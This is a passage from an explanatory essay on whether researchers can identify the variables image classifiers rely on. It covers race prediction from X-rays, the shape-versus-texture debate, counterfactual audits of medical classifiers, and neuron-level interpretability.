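Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Radiologists generally consider this impossible. The researchers used three large collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients, and six smaller collections of other images. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on chest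 X-rays and did nearly as well on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

Race was the label the network was trained to predict, whereas an ImageNet network can develop a face detector without being trained on that label. It is unclear which features of the image indicate race. Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious candidates, partly by checking how well each predicted race without the image.

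| What the program received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 at best |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 and 0.57 (two collections) |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 at best |
| Chest X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.96 and 0.94 (two collections) |
| Mammograms | 0.81 at best |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

They also looked for where in the image the cue was. Networks given only one ninth of the picture usually did almost as well as those given all of it. Heavy blurring and added noise reduced the AUC but left it above 0.6. The networks still did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Even with images of 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than guessing. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate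 any specific feature responsible.

These results are impressive, but several of the tests do not show what the original network relied on. For the filtered images and the single patches, the team trained new networks on the altered pictures, so success shows only that those pictures still contain information about race. Training ImageNet networks on blurred faces had the same limitation. If X-rays contain several cues to race, removing them one at a time and retraining will make each seem dispensable.

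The table covers only variables that hospitals had recorded. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and that their method of removing bone may have left some behind. Disease may also be part of the explanation, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. The paper lists this figure without discussing it, and the drop could have other causes, such as a smaller training set.

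### What researchers have found since

Later studies have explained part of the result. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), some of whom had also worked on the earlier study, measured what share of the pixels in each of 298,827 X-rays had each shade of grey. They gave a program only those shares, and it distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. Overall brightness and contrast therefore carry some of the information, which helps to explain why the networks needed no particular part of the picture.

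Shades of grey depend on the machine as well as the patient. When Burns and colleagues restricted the data to one model of scanner and a narrow range of voltage and exposure, networks that received the whole image still scored 0.99, so these settings can't be the whole explanation. But some of the grey-level signal may come from the settings, because programs that received only the counts gave less consistent results under the same restrictions.

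The network may also use the patient's position. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite 2024 work by William Lotter as showing that recording conditions such as the view contribute a great deal to the recognition of race. Bedside X-rays are a plausible reason. When a patient is too ill to stand, hospital staff usually take the X-ray at the bedside, with the beam passing from front to back instead of from back to front. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, the view is a clue to race that is unrelated to anatomy.

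Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google (2023) used a more direct method in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained an image generator to alter an X-ray in one respect at a time, and selected the changes that most affected the network's score. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then tried to describe those changes. The score for "Black" rose when the bones stood out more clearly, and fell when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher.

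The panel thought the last two were probably confounders, meaning they were correlated with race in these data for some unrelated reason. High collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays. The panel would have expected them to raise the score for "Black", because Black patients in the United States are more often in hospital. The score fell instead, perhaps because White patients were relatively more common among the bedside images in this collection. Lang and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses. In some of their experiments, the experts could see that the picture had changed but couldn't clearly describe how.

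The finding about bones is consistent with the earlier test, in which removing the brightest areas made little difference. A network may use the bones when they are visible and still have enough other cues without them.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, selected those it classified as coming from White or Asian patients with over 95% confidence, and had a system of language and image models list the differences between the two sets. The main differences were in medical devices, such as the position of a breathing tube or an implanted injection port, and in the number of normal findings.

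Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction of race, which goes further than their evidence. They compared two sets of images but never removed a tube from an image to see whether the score changed. On a benchmark with known answers, the system's first suggestion was right only 47% of the time. Devices in one spot also can't explain why the networks in the 2022 study usually needed only a ninth of the image to predict race.

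How networks predict race is better understood for other kinds of scan. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) traced most of the signal to areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and to flaws in the image. Networks still predicted race accurately after researchers removed the heart from the images, and did worse when the images showed little besides the heart. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted race less accurately and that these predictions transferred poorly to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks relied on known confounders to predict race.

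### Whether diagnostic networks use race

The practical worry is that a network trained to diagnose disease might use race without anybody knowing. Gichoya and colleagues write that diagnostic networks appear to use race, but they didn't test this in their experiments. They relied on earlier studies that found such networks less accurate for some groups, which can happen even when a network doesn't use group membership.

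Readouts show that networks trained only to diagnose disease contain significant information about race, age and sex, according to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). The amount of information about race may be modest. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network on 11 disease labels and added a readout for race. The readout's AUC was 0.64 on new images from the same collection and 0.62 on images from elsewhere, far below the 0.94 to 0.99 of networks trained to predict race. The studies differ in the patients and racial groups they include, so the gap is only a rough guide.

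Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how anyone can establish whether a network uses information about protected characteristics. Sutariya and Petersen report that Glocker's team also found that diagnostic networks contained about as much information about race as a network trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet network had learned nothing about diagnosing X-rays, so most of the information about race in the diagnostic networks probably didn't come from their diagnostic training.

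When Sutariya and Petersen cropped the images to a box around the lungs before training, the readout's AUC for race on outside images fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that investigators can reduce the information about race without knowing exactly what it consists of.

### Unknown, costly or impossible

"Nobody can know" could mean that nobody knows yet, that finding out takes too much work, or that no amount of work would be enough. The X-ray research supports the first reading. In 2022 nobody could say which cues the networks used to identify a patient's race, and researchers still don't have a complete list or know how much each cue counts. But they have found more cues since then, so the original failure was not evidence that the search was hopeless.

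There is also good evidence that identifying the variables takes a lot of work. Lang and colleagues needed a specially trained image generator and a panel of specialists to find three cues for one network. They add that the generator works well on standardised images such as X-rays but can do poorly on pictures that vary widely in background, pose and distance. Most ImageNet pictures vary in this way, so the same investigation would be harder for the networks in the face experiments. The amount of work also depends on the available tools. A program that compares thousands of images isn't limited by human short-term memory, but people still need to check its results if it is wrong half the time.

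None of these authors' arguments shows that knowing the variables is impossible. Søgaard's test shows that people can't understand a large model by reading it, but it doesn't rule out using experiments and software. Humphreys's definition includes the word "impossible", but somebody still has to show that a given network meets it. The definition is also about knowing every relevant factor, and a person can know that a network relies heavily on bone and slightly on lung size without knowing the rest.

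The argument that the variables cannot be known is strongest for a network whose answers depend on thousands of small contributions, none of which matters much alone. No short list of variables would describe such a network accurately, and no person could remember the full list. The results on race in X-rays look somewhat like this, because the information about race seems to be spread across the whole picture and across both coarse and fine detail. But a computer could store the full list and calculate the size of each contribution once somebody had chosen a measure.

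## The view that the variables can be measured by altering the images

Some researchers answer the argument from opacity with experiments. They name a variable, change it in a set of pictures while keeping everything else the same, and record how the network's output changes:

effect of a variable = average of (score for the original picture − score for the altered picture)

Calculating this doesn't require understanding the neurons or parameters, so an outside auditor can do it too. The network also stays the same, whereas researchers in the X-ray study often trained new networks on the altered pictures, which shows only what information those pictures contain.

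The hard part of altering one variable in an image is keeping everything else the same. A long dispute over whether ImageNet networks recognise objects by shape or by texture shows how much the results depend on this.

### Pictures in which shape and texture disagree

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (CNNs). They started with 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, and 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. All four networks classified every picture correctly.

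The simplest test is to remove the texture. When the researchers turned the objects into black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs and had never processed a silhouette, so they may have done worse because the pictures were unfamiliar, not because the texture was missing. This objection applies to any experiment that alters images, and the researchers designed their main experiment to try to avoid it.

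For that experiment, the researchers used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 hybrids like the ones Hermann and colleagues used, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network classifies that picture as a cat, it has used the shape. The analysis excluded hybrids whose shape and texture belonged to the same category. Ten people did the same task. They saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons.

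| | Followed the shape | Followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet, unlike people, classify objects mainly by texture.

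They attributed this to the training pictures. A network that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Tiny patches therefore contain much of the information needed for the task. The team also repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. This network followed the shape in 81% of cases instead of 22%.

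### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make several criticisms of the hybrids. The textures also contained colours and small shapes, and they covered the whole picture, while the shape took up only part of it. The icons that people clicked on showed outlines, which may have made people more likely to choose the shape. When shape and texture conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one without depending on it in ordinary photographs.

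Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They took 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which makes each square about 37 pixels wide.
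- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second. They then chose from an alphabetical list of 16 words, or clicked "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals, for people and five of the twelve networks.

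| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

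Disrupting local shape impaired recognition most, both in people and in all twelve networks. The researchers concluded that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can make them much less dependent on it. CLIP, which learned from captions, came closest to people.

Shuffled photographs are also unlike anything in ordinary training data, partly because the cuts add a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these edges by copying the grid lines from shuffled pictures onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54.0% of its accuracy when only the lines were added and 6.9% when the squares were shuffled too. The lines alone caused about half the loss in accuracy, although they also interrupt some real contours. Modern training may help partly because it often involves blanking out or mixing pieces of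 pictures, which makes shuffled pictures less unfamiliar, a possibility they acknowledge.

Cues can also substitute for one another, as the cues to race in X-rays may do, so that removing them one at a time makes each look unimportant. Removing cues together solves this problem. When the team removed two of the three cues from several collections of photographs, a ResNet-50 did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. The ranking was therefore not a result of cues substituting for one another.

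### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The proportions depend on which pictures researchers test. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when researchers reduced texture and 24% when they disrupted local shape. It depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the categories. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the exceptions.

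Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. Disrupting shape caused smaller losses on these than on everyday photographs. Removing colour caused substantial losses for most of the medical collections, but not for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Reducing texture caused moderate losses for tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference for retinas and skin. It caused large losses in all five satellite and aerial collections, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines. Removing colour also caused noticeable losses in these collections.

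Earlier training also affected the results. Satellite networks that started from a network trained on ImageNet, instead of from random parameters, lost up to 20% less when the researchers removed texture or colour, and up to 7% more when the researchers disrupted shape.

### Why the two teams disagree

Both teams tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Part of their disagreement is about what "texture" and "shape" mean. Geirhos and colleagues count a region as texture if its statistics are the same throughout, and their bottle "texture" is a picture of many bottles side by side. The neck of one bottle is a shape, but in that picture it is part of the texture. In the later experiment, the smoothing filter keeps the necks of bottles, while the 6 × 6 shuffle cuts through many of them. A network that relies on patterns a few dozen pixels wide would therefore classify by "texture" in the first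 experiment and lose accuracy when "local shape" is disrupted in the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have reflected reliance on local shape.

The teams also asked different questions. Suppose that an animal's fur adds three points to its category's score, its outline adds two, and a right answer requires two. When fur and outline indicate different animals, the network follows the fur, so the first experiment would show a strong preference for texture. But the network still recognises every cat when either cue is removed, so the second experiment would show no reliance on texture.

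Each design also somewhat favours the conclusion drawn from it. As a check, Geirhos and colleagues made a second set of hybrids by filling silhouettes with texture and leaving the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker with these pictures, which supports the objection about background texture.

The later experiment removed much more shape than texture. By the team's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The two measures have no common scale, so nobody can say exactly how much more shape was removed. But the network would be expected to perform worse after the larger removal, so the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% probably exaggerates the difference in its reliance on shape and texture.

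Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both designs in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they had ImageNet networks choose among all 1,000 labels for the original hybrids, the top answer matched the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. About three quarters of the answers matched neither. A percentage based only on the rest leaves those answers out, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognises 80% and 20%. People also had trouble naming the categories. Among 88 participants, agreement on the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

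Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures, each with only one of the two cues. Ten categories, such as hourglass, are recognisable mainly by shape, and ten, such as brain coral, mainly by texture. For each cue, they computed

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label among the network's answers)

so that a correct label in first place counts 1 and one in hundredth place counts 0.01. A ResNet-50's preference for texture, which is its sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of both sensitivities, was 0.49 on these pictures. On the original hybrids it was 0.77.

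The figure of 0.49 doesn't settle the dispute. It is near one half partly because the researchers deliberately chose categories and pictures in which networks could recognise both cues. The separate sensitivities are more useful. On the hybrids, networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to their input seemed to have the strongest preference for shape, but according to the new measure, that training had not made them more sensitive to either cue.

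Even "shape" may be too broad to count as one variable. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested how well 86 networks recognise the arrangement of a whole object and found that their preference for shape over texture does not fully explain this ability.

The dispute does not show that nobody can know. Both teams obtained stable numbers, and the main reasons for the difference are in the published methods. The results are also consistent on one point, that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends heavily on patterns much smaller than the whole object. To say how much texture counts, a researcher has to define texture, state how much of it they removed, and choose the pictures.

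### Covering parts of a picture

When a variable occupies one place in a picture, a researcher can cover that place and see whether the answer changes. This is called an occlusion test. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used one in 2019 on a network that sorts photographs of people into men and women. Pew's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* explains that the organisation trained more than 2,000 such networks to find out how the choice of training pictures affects accuracy. The most accurate type, trained on a mix of seven collections, was right 87% of the time.

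For Pew Research Center's interactive feature *How Does a Computer "See" Gender?*, researchers covered parts of staff members' faces and let readers look for the changes that made the network switch its answer. Baronavski and Bell (2020) report that it was difficult to find consistent, unambiguous patterns in which facial features mattered.

This could mean that the network relied on different things in different faces, but limits of the test could also produce this result. Covering a mouth hides the lipstick, the stubble and the shape of the lips all at once, so researchers can't tell from a changed answer which of them mattered. The cover itself is unusual and may affect the score. And if either the jaw or the eyebrows are enough for the network to reach its answer, covering only one of them won't change that answer. Researchers can check for this by covering regions in combination. Twenty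 regions have more than a million combinations, which is too many for a person to look at, but a computer can run that many pictures through a network.

An occlusion test could also help show whether an ordinary ImageNet network uses faces when it scores its own categories, a question the face experiments left open. Without retraining the network, a researcher could cover the faces in photographs of people wearing bow ties, cover equally large patches elsewhere in copies of the same photographs, and compare the scores for "bow tie".

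### Finding variables that nobody listed

All these experiments begin with a list of candidate variables, so they cannot detect a variable nobody has thought of. Some medical researchers avoid this limit by using an image generator to generate the changes, then asking doctors to name them.

The most thorough example is DeGrave, Cai and colleagues' *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). They examined five programs that classify marks on the skin as cancerous or not, including two smartphone apps. For each program, they trained generators to turn one photograph into two similar ones, one that the program scores as benign and one as malignant. The training penalised changes that didn't move the program's score in the intended direction. Two dermatologists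 independently reviewed thousands of pairs in random order, without knowing which picture was which, and described the differences in their own words.

For all five programs, the difference the dermatologists noted most often was how dark the mark was, a sign that dermatologists also use. But the programs also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, its brown spots and how pink it looked. The researchers tested pinkness directly by using software to shift the colours of 20,260 images without changing anything else. The scores moved as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. A pinker tint made an academic program called DeepDerm give more benign scores and the app Scanoma give more malignant ones. The researchers had found a variable without listing it in advance and then confirmed its effect by experiment.

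This method is better for finding variables than for ranking them, because how often doctors note a difference doesn't measure its importance. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for a program modelled on a competition winner, in 42% of its pairs, but the colour shifts had the largest effect on DeepDerm, lowering its score by up to 0.17. How often they note a difference also depends on how common it is in the photographs, on which changes the generator tends to make and on what doctors notice.

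Other teams have used generators in similar ways. Lang and colleagues applied theirs to a network that estimates haemoglobin, a blood protein, from photographs of the eye, and found that thicker eyeliner went with lower estimates. Probably nobody would have listed eyeliner as a candidate variable. The likely explanation is that women wear more make-up and have less haemoglobin on average. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, had pathologists describe changes in generated images of tumour tissue. They also separated the effect of the dye on the slides from that of the tissue's structure, and found that structure accounted for most of the change in one classifier's predictions about colorectal cancer. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a generator of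 retinal images that change a classifier's decision and that experts find realistic.

Realistic pictures reduce the worry about strange inputs, but a generator may change more than the researcher wants. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an editor that adds a named disease to a chest X-ray, and used it to test four programs that score X-rays for several diseases at once. Adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Even in the least affected program, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

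Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs use one disease as a shortcut to another. However, radiologists who checked the edited images found that the editor had also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases when it added fluid to the lungs, and in 35% to 50% for the other diseases. The larger heart may therefore have caused some of the changes in the scores. DeGrave and colleagues had a similar problem with darker background skin, which their generators often added to make a mark look malignant. They could not tell whether the programs were responding to skin colour or to poor lighting.

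In principle, researchers can separate such mixtures with better editing tools. Patterns that doctors overlook or have no words for are harder to deal with. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists write down anything they noticed, but acknowledge that the dermatologists, with their human habits of seeing, may still have missed patterns that only the programs use.

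## The view that the variables can be read from the network's neurons

Looking inside the network may reveal patterns that nobody would think to test from outside. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) suggests that individual neurons might be meaningful variables for the layers that follow. If so, anyone who could name all the neurons would have a list of the network's variables, including ones that doctors or photographers have never noticed.

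Reading variables from neurons works well for parts of one network, InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Ten neurons in its layer 3b respond to curves. According to *Curve Detectors*, each responds most strongly to curves at one angle and less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover all angles. Changes in brightness, texture or colour don't affect their responses.

### A neuron for cats and cars

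The deeper layers of InceptionV1 looked much less orderly. Neuron 55 in layer 4e, for example, responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known puzzle of this kind after *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described how neurons connect into circuits. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that two unrelated features had ended up on one neuron, since cats and cars shared no underlying feature as far as anyone could tell. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An observer can't tell from its activation which of its features the picture contains.

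The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads unrelated concepts over the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with five concepts stored in two neurons. Suppose the five are the corners of a regular pentagon, so that each concept is a direction 72 degrees from its neighbours, and the two neurons' outputs are the coordinates of a point. The strength of a concept is how far the point lies in that concept's direction:

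| | Only "dog" present | "Dog" and "heart" present |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple (between dog and heart) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.19 |

The strongest reading is correct when only one concept is present, but it can be for an absent concept when there are two. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely appear in the same patch of a photograph, such as a cat's face and the front of a car.

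If a layer works like this, naming its neurons one by one won't work, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Researchers then study these patterns instead of the neurons, hoping that each pattern will represent one concept.

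### Rereading the famous examples

Cammarata, who worked on the cat-and-car example, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the network's neurons are readable and that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Part of the problem was the method for making pictures of what a neuron detects. A program adjusts an image's pixels to maximize the neuron's output. Because ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, the program often adds whiskers and fur, even when they are incidental to what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team kept the procedure closer to the patterns of activity that real photographs produce, and also looked for the images that suppress the neuron most. They now interpret the neuron as detecting V shapes. A fox's pointed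 face, a burst of flame, the tapering front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. These details come from *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report by the journalist 高 (2026) for the Chinese technology site Leiphone.

The fireboat is better evidence than the fox, because neither "cat" nor "car" would lead anyone to expect it. But it is easy to find a loose description that fits a set of pictures after seeing them. A stricter test would be to draw V shapes in pictures without animals or vehicles, and round off the V in pictures of cats and cars, to see whether the neuron's output depends on the shape. This is the same kind of experiment as changing the tint of a skin photograph, except that it measures the output of one neuron instead of the final score.

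The second famous example is a circuit in which a car detector feeds a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and took it as a case of superposition, with the car signal stored among the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads out that combination, and he knows of no other published candidate for this kind of circuit. When his team traced the signals and cut connections, he writes, the "dog" neurons turned out to detect objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides. They feed the circuits for both dogs and cars. The pictures used to interpret the neurons had shown dogs because dogs far outnumber cars in the training data.

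If this is right, anyone who had listed the network's variables from the old pictures would have written down the wrong ones.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing begins to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. 高 gives the example of a neuron that responds first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow objects and to round objects, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. A neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

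Superposition would make the grouping of concepts on a neuron arbitrary, whereas recursive generalization gives a reason for each step from one concept to the next. But a few short steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain worked out afterwards proves little. Watching the neuron change during training is more convincing. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw that they came to respond to neighbouring concepts too. Even then, a neuron's history may make sense without the neuron having a short name. "Rapeseed, round things, dogs in fields and broccoli" is a variable in the sense of a learned pattern, but people would hardly recognise it as a property.

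### Networks that are easier to read

Cammarata blames the disorder in InceptionV1's late layers mainly on its architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections. Researchers have since improved the architecture of image networks to help the deep layers learn. He reports that with such improvements, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the first studies of InceptionV1. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The large versions have separate neurons for different cars, while a single neuron covers many kinds of car in the small ones. Unrelated concepts did not end up sharing neurons in the small versions.

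In a more extreme test, which 高 describes, Cammarata cut InceptionV1's layer 3b from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings at every angle, replacing the ten separate curve detectors, and two responded to various kinds of circle. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. Each original curve detector responds at about a tenth of the positions in a picture, so curves often occur together, and the pentagon example shows why superposition would work badly for features that do. The test across a range of network sizes is better, because it includes late layers, where the concepts are rarer.

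The strength of the 99% to 100% result depends on what "interpretable" means. The stated standard is finding a fairly clear explanation for the neuron. Judging that a description fits is an easier standard to meet than a test in which the description has to predict the neuron's output on new pictures. A judge who accepts "V shapes" will also count more neurons as interpretable than one who insists on "cats".

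The figure also applies only to the last layer, where neurons feed directly into the category scores. Training pushes these neurons towards the categories, so it isn't surprising that many have names like "car". But nobody can learn from such a name whether the network recognises cars by their wheels, their outline or the road underneath. For that, the earlier layers have to be readable too. Cammarata says that the improved network is broadly legible all the way through, but he gives no percentage for the other layers in his summary of the result. Building a new network that is easy to read also doesn't make older ones easier to read, including the AlexNet and VGG networks in the face experiments.

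Other researchers are divided about the essay. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

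### Tests on language models

The more systematic tests so far have been on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. These tests are evidence about image classifiers only by analogy, because the data and architectures differ.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and different standards, and he warns that the new one depends on how weak an output still counts and on what the judge treats as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to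 steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up that Cammarata co-wrote, tested descriptions more strictly. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of each in ordinary language. They then used the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used a description to pick out the passages that activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
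- The researchers replaced the neuron's strong outputs with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- The agents wrote new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. The second is harder and more relevant, because a vague description would give poor simulated outputs. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, but Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally acts as a neuron for tornadoes.

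In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

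Researchers could also examine the cat-and-car neuron by testing which category scores it raises, and whether it raises them in pictures of foxes and fireboats too.

### How many neurons, and on which data

Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons matter at once. Their model, a "mixture of experts", contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

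That percentage leaves out another group of neurons, which processes every token and which the team did not touch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when this group is counted. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

The reply also extends the measurement to 23 models. In all four families of "dense" models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

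| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't show that the neurons are hard to name, since a model could use 286,000 neurons for one token and each could have a clear description. But nobody could read that many descriptions for every answer, so a weaker form of the argument from opacity still holds. An image classifier like InceptionV1 is far smaller, and the same measurement on it would show whether a few dozen neurons or several thousand are enough for a typical photograph.

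Another objection is that the description of a neuron may depend on the data researchers use to produce it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people mostly want explanations for behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks which texts the Goodfire team used. testingthewaters suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. Shone and Dunlap likewise say that researchers gave up on neurons partly because explanations change with the dataset.

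The same objection applies to pictures. A neuron that responds to V shapes in ImageNet photographs might respond to something else in chest X-rays, which contain no foxes or cars, and the description "V shapes" would then be misleading. Researchers can test the neuron on X-rays too. But each description is a prediction about certain kinds of picture, so researchers need to check the descriptions again when the pictures change.

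### Single neurons or combinations

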